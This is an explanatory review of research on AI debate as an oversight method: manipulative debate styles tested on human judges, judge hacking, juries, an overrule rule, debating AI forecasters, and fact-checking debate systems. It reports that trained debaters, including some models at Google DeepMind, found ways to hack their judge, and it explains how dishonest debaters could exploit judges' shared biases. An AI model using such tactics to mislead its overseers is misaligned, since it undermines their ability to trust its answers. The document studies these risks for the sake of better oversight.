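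In most of the debates, one side argued in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The styles relied on first impressions, length, technical-sounding language or faulty logic. In some debates the side accusing the real culprit used the style, and in others the side accusing the innocent suspect did. The team kept the debates otherwise as similar as possible so it could separate the effect of the style from the effect of arguing for the truth.

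The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one of 68 debates. On average, using one of the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). Judges chose the side that spoke first 67% of the time when it used one of the styles, and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that difference is the effect of adding the style to one side.

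The styles helped whichever side used them. If 55% of judges would name the real culprit in an ordinary debate, an effect of this size would raise that share to about 64% when the honest side used the style and lower it to about 46% when the dishonest side did. In the second case, most judges would convict an innocent person even though the evidence in the story was the same.

Before the study, Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six model judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and replaced the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, not the effect of a typical long or jargon-filled speech. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length,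 all in the same direction, but each came from a small part of the sample, and the experiment cannot show which style is the most dangerous. The debates also came from only four stories.

Selecting debate styles for their effect on the judge makes the study a weaker guide to how often ordinary debates mislead people. This matters less for training, which also keeps whatever works on the judge. A debater that learns from many thousands of verdicts could find more effective styles than a team that tried four. Models at Google DeepMind similarly found ways to hack their judge that nobody had suggested.

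The study's title claims more than its results support. In each debate, only one side used a manipulative style. In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so both would learn to write that way. If the styles helped honest and dishonest debaters equally, their effects might largely cancel out. They would do lasting damage if dishonest debaters gained more from them, which is plausible because a debater with better evidence has less need of tricks. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used these styles, or a single adviser with no opponent, who might have moved verdicts by more than 8.6 points.

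In Liu and colleagues' debates about four mystery stories, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people favour the first speaker. But they kept the order of speakers fixed within each story, so the real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The gap may be partly because the second pair of mysteries was harder. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, so the debates did little to help them identify the culprit.

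After the verdict, the team asked participants whether they had noticed a bias. Only 88 people correctly named the side that had used a manipulative style, and they were less likely than the other participants to have chosen that side (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or people who had already decided against a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

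Of the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. The first group may have been better judges to begin with, or may have had stories in which the physical evidence was plainer, but the gap suggests that a checklist directing judges to the evidence behind each claim could help. Liu and colleagues mention that such procedures have made court judges' decisions more consistent, though nobody has yet tried one in an AI debate.

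### Asking a jury

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that using a diverse jury instead of a single judge might reduce this risk. Whether a jury helps depends on what kinds of errors the jurors make.

Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors have nothing to do with one another. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

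0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

With seven jurors the figure is 87.4%, because it is unlikely that four or more will go wrong on the same question by accident.

Now suppose the jurors share a bias that misleads them on a quarter of the questions. Each juror is right 10% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. A single juror is still right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), so testing jurors one at a time would not reveal a difference.

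| | One juror | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70.0% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| Shared bias, all questions | 70.0% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Shared bias, only the questions where it misleads | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

A jury with a shared bias never exceeds 75% accuracy, however many jurors are added. On the questions where the bias misleads, the jury does worse than a single juror because the majority outvotes the occasional juror who is right. Those questions would make up a quarter of an ordinary survey, but a dishonest debater can try to steer the argument towards them. If the debater always succeeds, replacing one juror with seven reduces the chance of a correct verdict from one in ten to about one in 370.

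Carro and colleagues tested several ways of combining human judgements:

| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | no discussion |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

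Majority and confidence-weighted votes show the largest gains from debate, at more than 19 points each, and only these gains and the single judges' are statistically significant. The voting itself contributed less to these gains than it seems, because Carro and colleagues formed the juries by grouping verdicts from people in two of the other conditions, rather than recruiting new jurors. Individually, those people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Majority voting added about one point to that, and weighting by confidence added about four. If three jurors with that accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The majority vote fell a little short of this, but the sample is too small to say that the jurors' errors were linked.

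Voting also makes accuracy before the debate look worse. Many of the groups consisted mostly of people who were wrong at that point, so a majority vote gave the wrong answer. A method that exaggerates mistakes before a debate and correct answers after it will show a large gain, even if it adds little to the final accuracy.

Discussion among people barely changed their accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator and ended within a point of where they started. In mixed groups of people and models, one person discussed the question with two models, each arguing for one of the answers. Accuracy rose by three points, which could be chance.

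Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one, so that one side always had a majority of one. When panels of three had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so a single mistaken judge sometimes persuaded two who had been right.

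When panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority. In panels of three, minority judges who were right changed their answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who were wrong. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false positions may have been more persuasive, which would be evidence against the hope that lies are harder to defend. They acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may just have stuck to their instructions more firmly.

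Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the calculation above, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. However, the diverse judges were also given different personal backgrounds to act out, so it isn't clear that using several models caused the improvement. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any method, so a developer who can run only a few judges would do better to vary them than to add more of the same.

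### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A jury does not help with a bias that everyone shares. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving sketched a change to the rules of debate that might help. The change assumes that people answer most questions correctly and that nobody knows which ones they get wrong.

Let *ε* be the largest share of questions on which human judgement could be wrong, for example 1%. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice has to win even if Bob replaces the human answers with any answers he likes, on any set of questions he chooses, up to a share *ε* of the total.

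Suppose a debate could ask a person any of 1,000 equally likely questions, so Bob may overrule ten. If Alice's conclusion needs only a majority of 40 separate findings, she still has 30 after Bob turns ten against her. But if it rests on a chain of five essential steps, Bob can defeat it by overruling just one.

The rule works because Bob can use his allowance to correct real mistakes. If people are wrong on no more than ten of the 1,000 questions, Bob can correct all of those mistakes, and a false claim that depends on them then fails. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any errors on a share *ε* of the questions. As in prover–estimator debate, the drawback is that some true claims lose because the arguments for them are too fragile.

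Bob's list of rejections would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, as in cross-examination. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters can ask this copy, called Cliff, whether he would reject the human answer. The organisers check that Cliff stays within the allowance by asking him a random sample of questions and counting his rejections. However, Cliff must have worked out in advance where the human errors might be, which could be very hard.

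Irving's larger worry is about which questions to count when measuring the 1%. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters may lead them to strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, and all of those could fall within the 1%. If Bob's allowance is a share of ordinary questions, he may be able to overrule every answer that matters in such a debate, and an honest Alice would have no way to win. A reader of the post raised a version of this objection in which a machine that answers questions about computer programs replaces the human judge. Bob could reject every answer relevant to one program, since those are a tiny fraction of all the answers the machine could give.

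The organisers could instead measure the allowance on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe these questions, so Bob could no longer overrule everything. But they would then have to assume that people answer at least 99% of the strange questions correctly, and an error rate measured on familiar questions gives no assurance of that.

The same reader asked how anyone could find out what *ε* is when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that it is sometimes possible to put a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time. Otherwise, developers could raise *ε* until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little. Irving didn't think much of this option. Its defect is that the resulting value depends on how much caution the developers can tolerate, not on how often people are wrong.

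### Why the four results are compatible

The experiments asked different questions, and a single hypothetical judge could produce all their main results, even though the findings seem to conflict. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. found that debate helps people, Recchia et al. found no overall benefit, and Liu et al. reported that biases compromise the method.

Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time without help and 60% of the time after a debate. Debate has improved on her first answer, as Carro and colleagues also found. If she instead hears a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time and is equally persuasive either way, she stays at 50%, so debate also beats consultancy, as Rahman and colleagues found. But if she has access to a model that is right 75% of the time, she could score 75% by copying it, and a debate that gets her to 60% looks like a waste of effort. Participants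 in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues were in roughly this position. Finally, suppose one of her debaters adopts a manipulative style, with the effect that Liu and colleagues measured. She will be right about 69% of the time when that debater argues for the true answer and about 51% when it argues for the false one.

The strength of people's beliefs probably matters too. Few of Carro's judges are likely to have cared much about supersonic aircraft, and they changed their minds fairly readily. The judges who were least confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, though the difference was not significant. Views on COVID-19 are often tied to politics and personal experience, and the sceptics gained much less on that topic. A supervisor of AI research may be more like the sceptics than like the people who had never thought about mirror life, since experts can be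 attached to their theories.

Someone who just wants a correct answer could ask the best available model, and having people judge a debate has not yet shown a clear benefit over doing that. The evidence is more favourable for supervisors, who need to catch that model's mistakes, but it comes from small groups and short debates, with debaters that had not been trained to persuade human judges.

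## Debate and deliberation between AI forecasters

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answer and could mark the judge's verdict at once. In forecasting, the answer isn't known yet. A forecaster asked whether a bill will pass by June gives a probability, which is scored after the outcome is known. For short-term questions, this weakens one of the main reasons for debate, because developers can test a model against outcomes, or even train it on them, without relying on anyone's approval. They can't do that for a question about 2050, and anyone who has to act before an outcome is known must still decide which arguments to believe.

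### Scoring a probability

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster. Someone who gave a 30% chance to an event that then happened may have estimated the probability correctly, so researchers average forecasters' scores over many questions.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

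Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, the figure that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives for an unskilled predictor.

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.0, while a forecast of 1% gets 0.98 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% gets an infinite log loss.

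Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If the true probability of an event is *q*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is uncertainty that the forecaster can't remove without learning more. The second is the penalty for the gap between *p* and *q*, which is zero only when the two are equal.

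### Two good speeches about a rare event

Suppose 10% of bills of a certain kind become law. A judge who knows only this rate and forecasts 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Two debaters then argue equally well, one that the bill will pass and the other that it will fail. The judge, impressed that there is a real case on each side, moves to 30%. Her expected score worsens to 0.09 + 0.2² = 0.13, although neither debater has said anything false.

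The speeches might still help the judge tell likely bills from unlikely ones, but this improves her score little when the events are rare. Suppose half of these bills have a 2% chance and the other half 18%. Learning which bills were in which half would improve her score only from 0.09 to 0.084. If the speeches also made her overestimate every bill's chance by 20 percentage points, she would score 0.124, worse than if she had heard nothing.

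A careful judge could start from 10% and let two equally strong cases cancel out. Someone could also correct her forecasts afterwards, if past outcomes showed that she usually overestimates. But assigning sides suits this kind of question poorly. In the reading experiments, one debater defended the right answer, whereas here the best answer is "10%", which neither debater defends. Lies about the facts debaters cite may still be harder to defend than to expose, but that doesn't help the judge decide how much those facts should change her estimate. A better format might have the debaters argue over whether a stated probability is too high or too low, as the prover does in prover–estimator debate.

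### From opponents to colleagues

Researchers who combine several models for forecasting have mostly used cooperative debate, which lacks the opposing goals and judge of the 2018 proposal. Du, Li and colleagues introduced the usual version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported better results on mathematical and factual questions. In their version, according to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the models revise their answers over a fixed number of rounds.

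A model deliberating in a group has no incentive to defend a mistake, so it can switch to a better answer as soon as one appears, but it can just as easily switch to a worse one. Voting could also explain the group's success more simply, since a majority vote among several models often beats a single model even if they never communicate.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles to study what the discussion contributes. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. In one, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is truthful. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, which makes Olivia a knave, and the fourth player, Peter, is the spy.

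Three models first solved the puzzle separately, then discussed the players one at a time. Each model could revise its view after each discussion. A majority vote decided every player's role, with GPT-5 breaking ties. Wu and colleagues changed one feature at a time, such as the number of models, the mix of models, the order of discussion, or whether the models could see each other's confidence. They tested each arrangement on 100 puzzles.

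The models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most. Changing the order or showing confidence helped little. Pressure from the majority made models less likely to correct a mistake on their own, and effective teams overturned a wrong consensus. Models improved most when they changed their answers in response to valid reasoning.

This is encouraging for puzzles, where a model in the minority can point to a contradiction that the others can check, but a forecaster who disagrees with the majority about an election rarely has such decisive evidence.

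### Why averaging is hard to beat

The counterpart of a vote among forecasters is the average or median of their probabilities. Suppose three forecasters say 20%, 40% and 90%. Their Brier scores average 0.34 whether or not the event happens, while their average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the three forecasts. This holds in general:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

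An average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains most when they disagree. If the three forecasters talk and all settle on 50%, which was already their average, the group's forecast hasn't changed. Discussion is useful only if it moves the average closer to the truth.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining weaker AI forecasters can match the strongest one. The researchers took forecasts by 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events, and divided the forecasters into 16 groups, some of them overlapping, by the questions they shared. In 11 groups, a combination of two weaker forecasters, with weights learned from earlier forecasts, matched or beat the strongest one. In all 16, such a pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. But each group had about 70 possible pairs,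 so someone who combines two weak models at random shouldn't expect the same result. Adding more models did not consistently help.

Averaging can also be less accurate than a very good forecaster alone. In a tournament on the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combinations rarely beat the best individual. The best human and the best model together produced a ranking that correlated at 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone. However, nobody knew which forecaster was best until the results were in.

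### Models that read one another's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, compared independent AI forecasts with forecasts updated after discussion. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people and bots forecast future events. Three models each gave a probability and their reasons, then read all three forecasts and updated their own. The group's forecast was the median of the three, both before and after this exchange.

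Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. In half the conditions every model saw all three pieces, and in the other half each model saw a different one.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
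| Mixed models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The significant improvement, in the first row, is about 4%, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm made four such comparisons without adjusting for their number, and the simplest adjustment would raise the *p*-value to about 0.07. The result is therefore suggestive, and the gain is small. But the baseline is the right one, because the "before" forecast already combines three models.

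The copies may have gained nothing because they probably shared the same mistakes, like the panels of identical judges that Carro and colleagues tested. Gemini's log loss rose the most, by about 0.05, but the study was too small to compare the three models reliably.

Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help more when each model had different information, but it didn't. Another model had summarised that information from Metaculus comments, and models given all of it forecast no better than models given none. The models therefore had little of value to share, which may explain the result. It also means the experiment couldn't show whether debate helps forecasters pool useful evidence.

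### Different evidence for each forecaster

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, showed a benefit from dividing the evidence among forecasters, although the source of that benefit is harder to identify than they suggest. Their reasoning starts from the fact that averaging can't cancel mistakes that forecasters share. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *c*, the error variance of their average is (1 + 2*c*)/3 times that of a single forecaster. This fraction is one third when the errors are independent, two thirds when *c* is 0.5, and one when *c* is 1. Giving the forecasters different documents should make *c* smaller.

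The InfoDelphi system starts with up to 20 documents per question. It gives the more relevant half to all three copies of one model and splits the rest among them. With 20 documents, each copy begins with ten shared documents and three or four of its own. Each copy makes a forecast and writes an argument that cites its evidence. The others then see the argument and the cited documents, but not the probability, so they can't just move towards the group's number. Each copy then makes a second forecast, and the system averages these three.

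The system's final step corrects a bias towards "yes". It moves averaged forecasts above 30% halfway towards 30%, and those below 30% a fifth of the way, so 70% becomes 50% and 10% becomes 14%. Li and colleagues added this step because language models tend to be overconfident that unlikely events will happen. The judge in the example about bills made much the same error, though in this system nobody had argued an assigned side.

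Using GPT-5.4-mini, InfoDelphi had a Brier score of 0.1575 on 250 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and 0.2006 on 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark. The best of nine other methods was ordinary cooperative debate, in which every copy of the model reads everything. It scored 0.1815 and 0.2433, so InfoDelphi's scores were 13% and 18% lower.

The correction accounts for some of this lead. Without it, InfoDelphi is about 9% better on both sets. Li and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time, with these results on the Polymarket questions:

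| Arrangement | Brier score before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.1647 | 0.1575 |
| No exchange, only an average | 0.1698 | 0.1596 |
| Exchange of probabilities without arguments | 0.1687 | 0.1585 |
| Every copy reads everything and shares its probability | 0.1815 | 0.1650 |

Only the last row is significantly worse than the full system. Li and colleagues conclude that private evidence accounts for most of the improvement. However, the copies in the last row also see each other's probabilities, which is a second difference from the full system. When the copies all read everything but exchanged only arguments and citations, they scored 0.1649, almost exactly the same as the full system before correction. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities therefore worked as well as dividing up the documents. On FutureX, private evidence made a further difference,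 with scores of 0.2212 and 0.2426 before correction.

Three copies of the model that read partly different documents and never communicated scored 0.1698 before correction. Letting them exchange arguments improved the score by only 0.005, which could be chance. Most of the advantage over ordinary cooperative debate came from averaging the separate forecasts.

Shared evidence seems to make the models herd. In ordinary cooperative debate, the copies' disagreement fell by roughly three quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Choi, Zhu and Li that, in a simplified model of how agents update their beliefs, discussion among agents with the same evidence does not change their expected accuracy.

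Of the Polymarket questions, 23.2% resolved "yes", and someone who answered 23.2% every time would have scored 0.1782. InfoDelphi beat this kind of constant forecast on both sets of questions, before and after correction, while none of the nine other methods beat it on either set, even with all the documents to read. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, since nobody knows the exact share in advance, but a forecaster with a record of similar questions could have guessed it roughly.

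Li and colleagues chose the correction's settings using the same Polymarket questions, then applied them unchanged to FutureX, where they also helped. Both sets consist of past questions, so the documents may contain information from after the forecast date, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of leakage. Li and colleagues checked their documents for the first kind.

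### Mapping the arguments

Other researchers keep the arguments for and against a forecast separate and calculate a result from them. In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), Irwin, Rago and Toni designed a system in which people or AI agents argue that a proposed probability should be higher or lower, and support or attack each other's arguments. The system flags forecasters who act inconsistently, for example by lowering the probability after finding the case for raising it stronger, and combines the forecasts of the rest. Their evaluation suggested that the system could make people's forecasts more accurate.

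Görür, Rago and Toni applied a similar idea to language models in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (2025). Two or three agents, some of which draw on outside sources, each map the arguments for and against a claim about the future, and the system merges the maps. The researchers found that combining agents could improve accuracy, especially with three.

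Under one common rule for scoring such maps, every argument has a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose two arguments in favour have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and a single argument against has a strength of 0.5. The rule combines the two in favour into 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. This is 0.3 more than the strength of the argument against, so the forecast moves 30% of the way from its starting point to 100%. A forecast that starts at 10% rises to 37%.

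If the two sides are equally strong, the forecast stays at 10%, so the rule avoids the error of the judge who drifted to 30%. But if an agent restates the argument of strength 0.5 in different words and the system counts it again, the supporting side's strength rises to 0.9 and the forecast to 46%, without any new evidence. A reader can see the duplicate on the map and remove it, whereas it is harder to correct for repetition that a judge has absorbed from a speech.

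### What the tournament bots do

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, so leakage isn't a concern. These tournaments are good tests of whole systems, but the bots differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell how much any one feature affects the results.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the top ten bots' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared them with the professionals' on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The combined bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 a year earlier. The best bot alone scored −4.51 in spring 2026, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Teams of more than ten did worse as weaker bots joined. The bots never read each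 other's reasoning, so any gain from teaming them came from combining their forecasts.

Most successful bots already combine several forecasts internally. Metaculus reports that 39 developers, including 29 prize winners, answered a survey after the fall 2025 tournament. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. The practice is so common that it no longer separates good bots from bad ones. In the spring 2026 survey, reported in Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?*, bots that combined forecasts had slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.19), and bots that criticised their own forecasts did about as well as the rest (−0.07). Only 42 bots had made enough forecasts to be included, and none of the 33 features in the survey had a statistically significant relationship with performance after adjustment for the number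 of tests.

Developers of forecasting bots disagree about whether debate helps. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one developer started with 13 roles, including a proponent and an opponent, and reduced them to two models whose forecasts the bot averaged with fixed weights. The developer wrote that the extra roles "didn't justify the complexity or cost". Another wrote "Debate is powerful" but gave no details. Several developers reported worse results after making their bots more complicated, but few can afford careful comparisons, so these reports are mostly impressions.

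Role-playing seems to be a poor source of disagreement. In one informal trial and one experiment with 30 questions, Metaculus found little or no benefit from giving a model several personalities. A prize winner from fall 2025 also called this a mistake, and said the model making the final forecast was bad at being truly critical. These findings agree with the results for copies of one model, since a change of character doesn't give a model new evidence.

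A common alternative is to ask one model to think about both outcomes. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write a short scenario in which the answer is "no" and another in which it is "yes". It then reminds them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This reminder may keep vivid scenarios from swaying the forecast. The bots were competitive for a long time with little more than this prompt. Metaculus says that in 2025 they did one internet search, ran the prompt five times and combined the answers. One of them placed second out of 96 in the second quarter of that year, but Metaculus reports that none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

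The AIA Forecaster comes closer to having a judge. Several agents research a question independently, and a supervisor model tries to resolve their differences. Metaculus reports that it did better than a single agent. The agents choose their own forecasts, however, so their disagreement is sincere. In tests by Li and colleagues, a version with eleven agents scored worse than ordinary cooperative debate on both sets of questions.

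### The missing test of assigned sides

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which AI debaters argue assigned sides of real forecasting questions before a separate judge. Results on deliberation can't substitute for such a test, because models that deliberate may change their answers and have no reason to hide weaknesses in their case. Assigned debaters must keep arguing for "yes" or "no" even when their own forecast favors the other side.

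The nearest experiment is in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which gave four models 100 questions about events in December 2024, using 38 prompts. One prompt had the model write out a debate between two sides before giving its forecast. Compared with a prompt that only asked for a probability, this lowered the Brier score by 0.003, which was far from statistically significant. The average forecast barely changed, from 45.3% without the debate to 46.2% with it.

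The large shift in the example about bills did not appear here. But the same model wrote both speeches and judged them, so the debate gave it no arguments it couldn't have produced alone. The forecasts also started close to 50%, which left little room for a pull towards the middle. Two prompts did make a significant difference, and both made the forecasts worse. One encouraged Bayesian reasoning, the formal method of updating probabilities on evidence, so even advice that sounds sensible needs testing.

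A proper test would need many questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 Polymarket questions, and no difference between any two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Judging by Schneider and Schramm's results, a study would need about 270 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02 in log loss if forecasts changed as unevenly as they did in the mixed groups with shared information. It would need about 1,100 with the larger variation they saw when each model had different information.

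The test would also have to separate the effect of the debate from that of the evidence, as in the reading experiments. A judge who hears two debaters quote ten articles should be compared with the same judge reading only those articles. The debate also needs to be compared with an average of independent forecasts that costs as much to produce. A good share of the questions should be about rare events, where two persuasive speeches could do the most harm.

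## Opposing AI advisers in fact-checking and investment decisions

People consult opposing AI advisers to make better decisions, such as whether to share a story or buy a stock, and not to train a model. Developers usually prompt existing models to take sides, so the hope that self-play training will favour honesty does not apply to these advisers. The person deciding may want reasons as well as a verdict. An editor has to explain to readers why a claim is false, and an investor needs to know what would change the advice. A debate supplies reasons on both sides, but they may not lead to a better decision.

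### Eight debaters and a panel of judges

Han, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond Detection*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, describe ED2D, a system that debates whether a news claim is true. GPT-4o plays every part. One team of four agents must argue that the claim is true and another team of four that it is fake, in five stages:

1. Each team makes an opening statement.
2. Each team rebuts the other's case.
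3. The teams debate freely, using evidence from outside sources.
4. Each team makes a closing statement.
5. A panel of judge agents decides.

For the third stage, the system picks out up to five names or concepts from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. Debaters use the supporting and refuting passages, and the judges can also consult the neutral ones. The judges score the teams on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethical considerations. The two teams' scores on each criterion must add up to seven, which rules out a tie.

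Han and colleagues tested the system on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes examined between January and June 2025. Its editors rated 252 false and 196 true. GPT-4o's training data ended before that period, so the model could not have memorised the verdicts, although Wikipedia may have covered some of the claims by the time of the test.

| Method | Accuracy without outside evidence | Accuracy with outside evidence |
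|---|---|---|
| One model answers directly | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| One model reasons step by step | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Two debaters and a judge | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Five-stage debate | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Giving the single model evidence raised its accuracy by about nine percentage points, roughly as much as an ordinary debate without evidence did. When both had evidence, two debaters and a judge got only about six more claims right than one model answering directly. The five-stage debate got another 32 right, but it used many more agents and produced much more text. Han and colleagues did not compare it with a vote among a similar number of independent answers, so the gain may not come from the opposition between the teams. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model that they trained on labelled examples, reached 75.3% accuracy, only 12 claims behind the five-stage debate.

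One debate was about whether flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air. The team arguing "true" cited Wikipedia on the fine droplets that flushing produces. Its opponents replied that there was little evidence of people falling ill this way. The judges sided with the first team, partly because it appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a possible harm before it is proven. That principle is a good reason to close the lid, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. A panel that scores ethics and clarity alongside factuality can confuse a reason to act with evidence for a claim.

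### What readers believed when the system was wrong

Han and colleagues then recruited 200 people to judge claims from Snopes25, ten true and ten false for each person. Half the participants saw only claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the other half only claims it had got wrong. Within each half, 25 people saw the claim alone, 25 saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, 25 saw the article from Snopes, and 25 saw both explanations. Everyone knew that some explanations might be unreliable AI text, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. These are the shares of claims they judged correctly:

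| What readers saw | ED2D right, false claims | ED2D right, true claims | ED2D wrong, false claims | ED2D wrong, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was wrong, its readers did about 17 percentage points worse than people who had no help, even though the transcript included four agents arguing for the right answer. They also became more willing to share the false claims. Many readers may simply have accepted the verdict that ED2D announced, whereas people in the debates that Rahman and colleagues ran on COVID-19 and climate claims had to reach their own. Han and colleagues did not show anyone the debate without the verdict, so their study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the verdict.

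ED2D was right on 77.9% of the claims. Weighted by how often ED2D was right and wrong on true and false claims, the results in the table imply that its readers would judge about 73% of all claims correctly, compared with 65% for people without help. Copying ED2D's verdict every time would raise their accuracy to 78%. Readers of the Snopes article would be right about 86% of the time, and adding ED2D's debate would not change that figure on average, because the harm from its mistakes cancels the benefit from its correct verdicts. ED2D would therefore be most useful for claims that no professional has checked yet.

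The people who had seen only correct explanations later judged ten new claims without help. Those who had read ED2D's debates were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for people who had seen no explanations. This suggests that readers learned something from the debates about spotting false claims. People who had read the mistaken debates were not given this test, and they might have learned the wrong lessons just as well.

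### Assistants with a political slant

An adviser can also take a side without having a particular answer to defend. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials from 2025 in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a neutral or a politically slanted version of GPT-4o. People with a slanted assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias than those with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when the assistant's views opposed their own.

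A plausible explanation is that people check a source they disagree with and accept one that seems impartial. However, the participants underrated the slanted assistants and overrated the neutral ones, so if given the choice, they might well have picked the assistant that helped them less.

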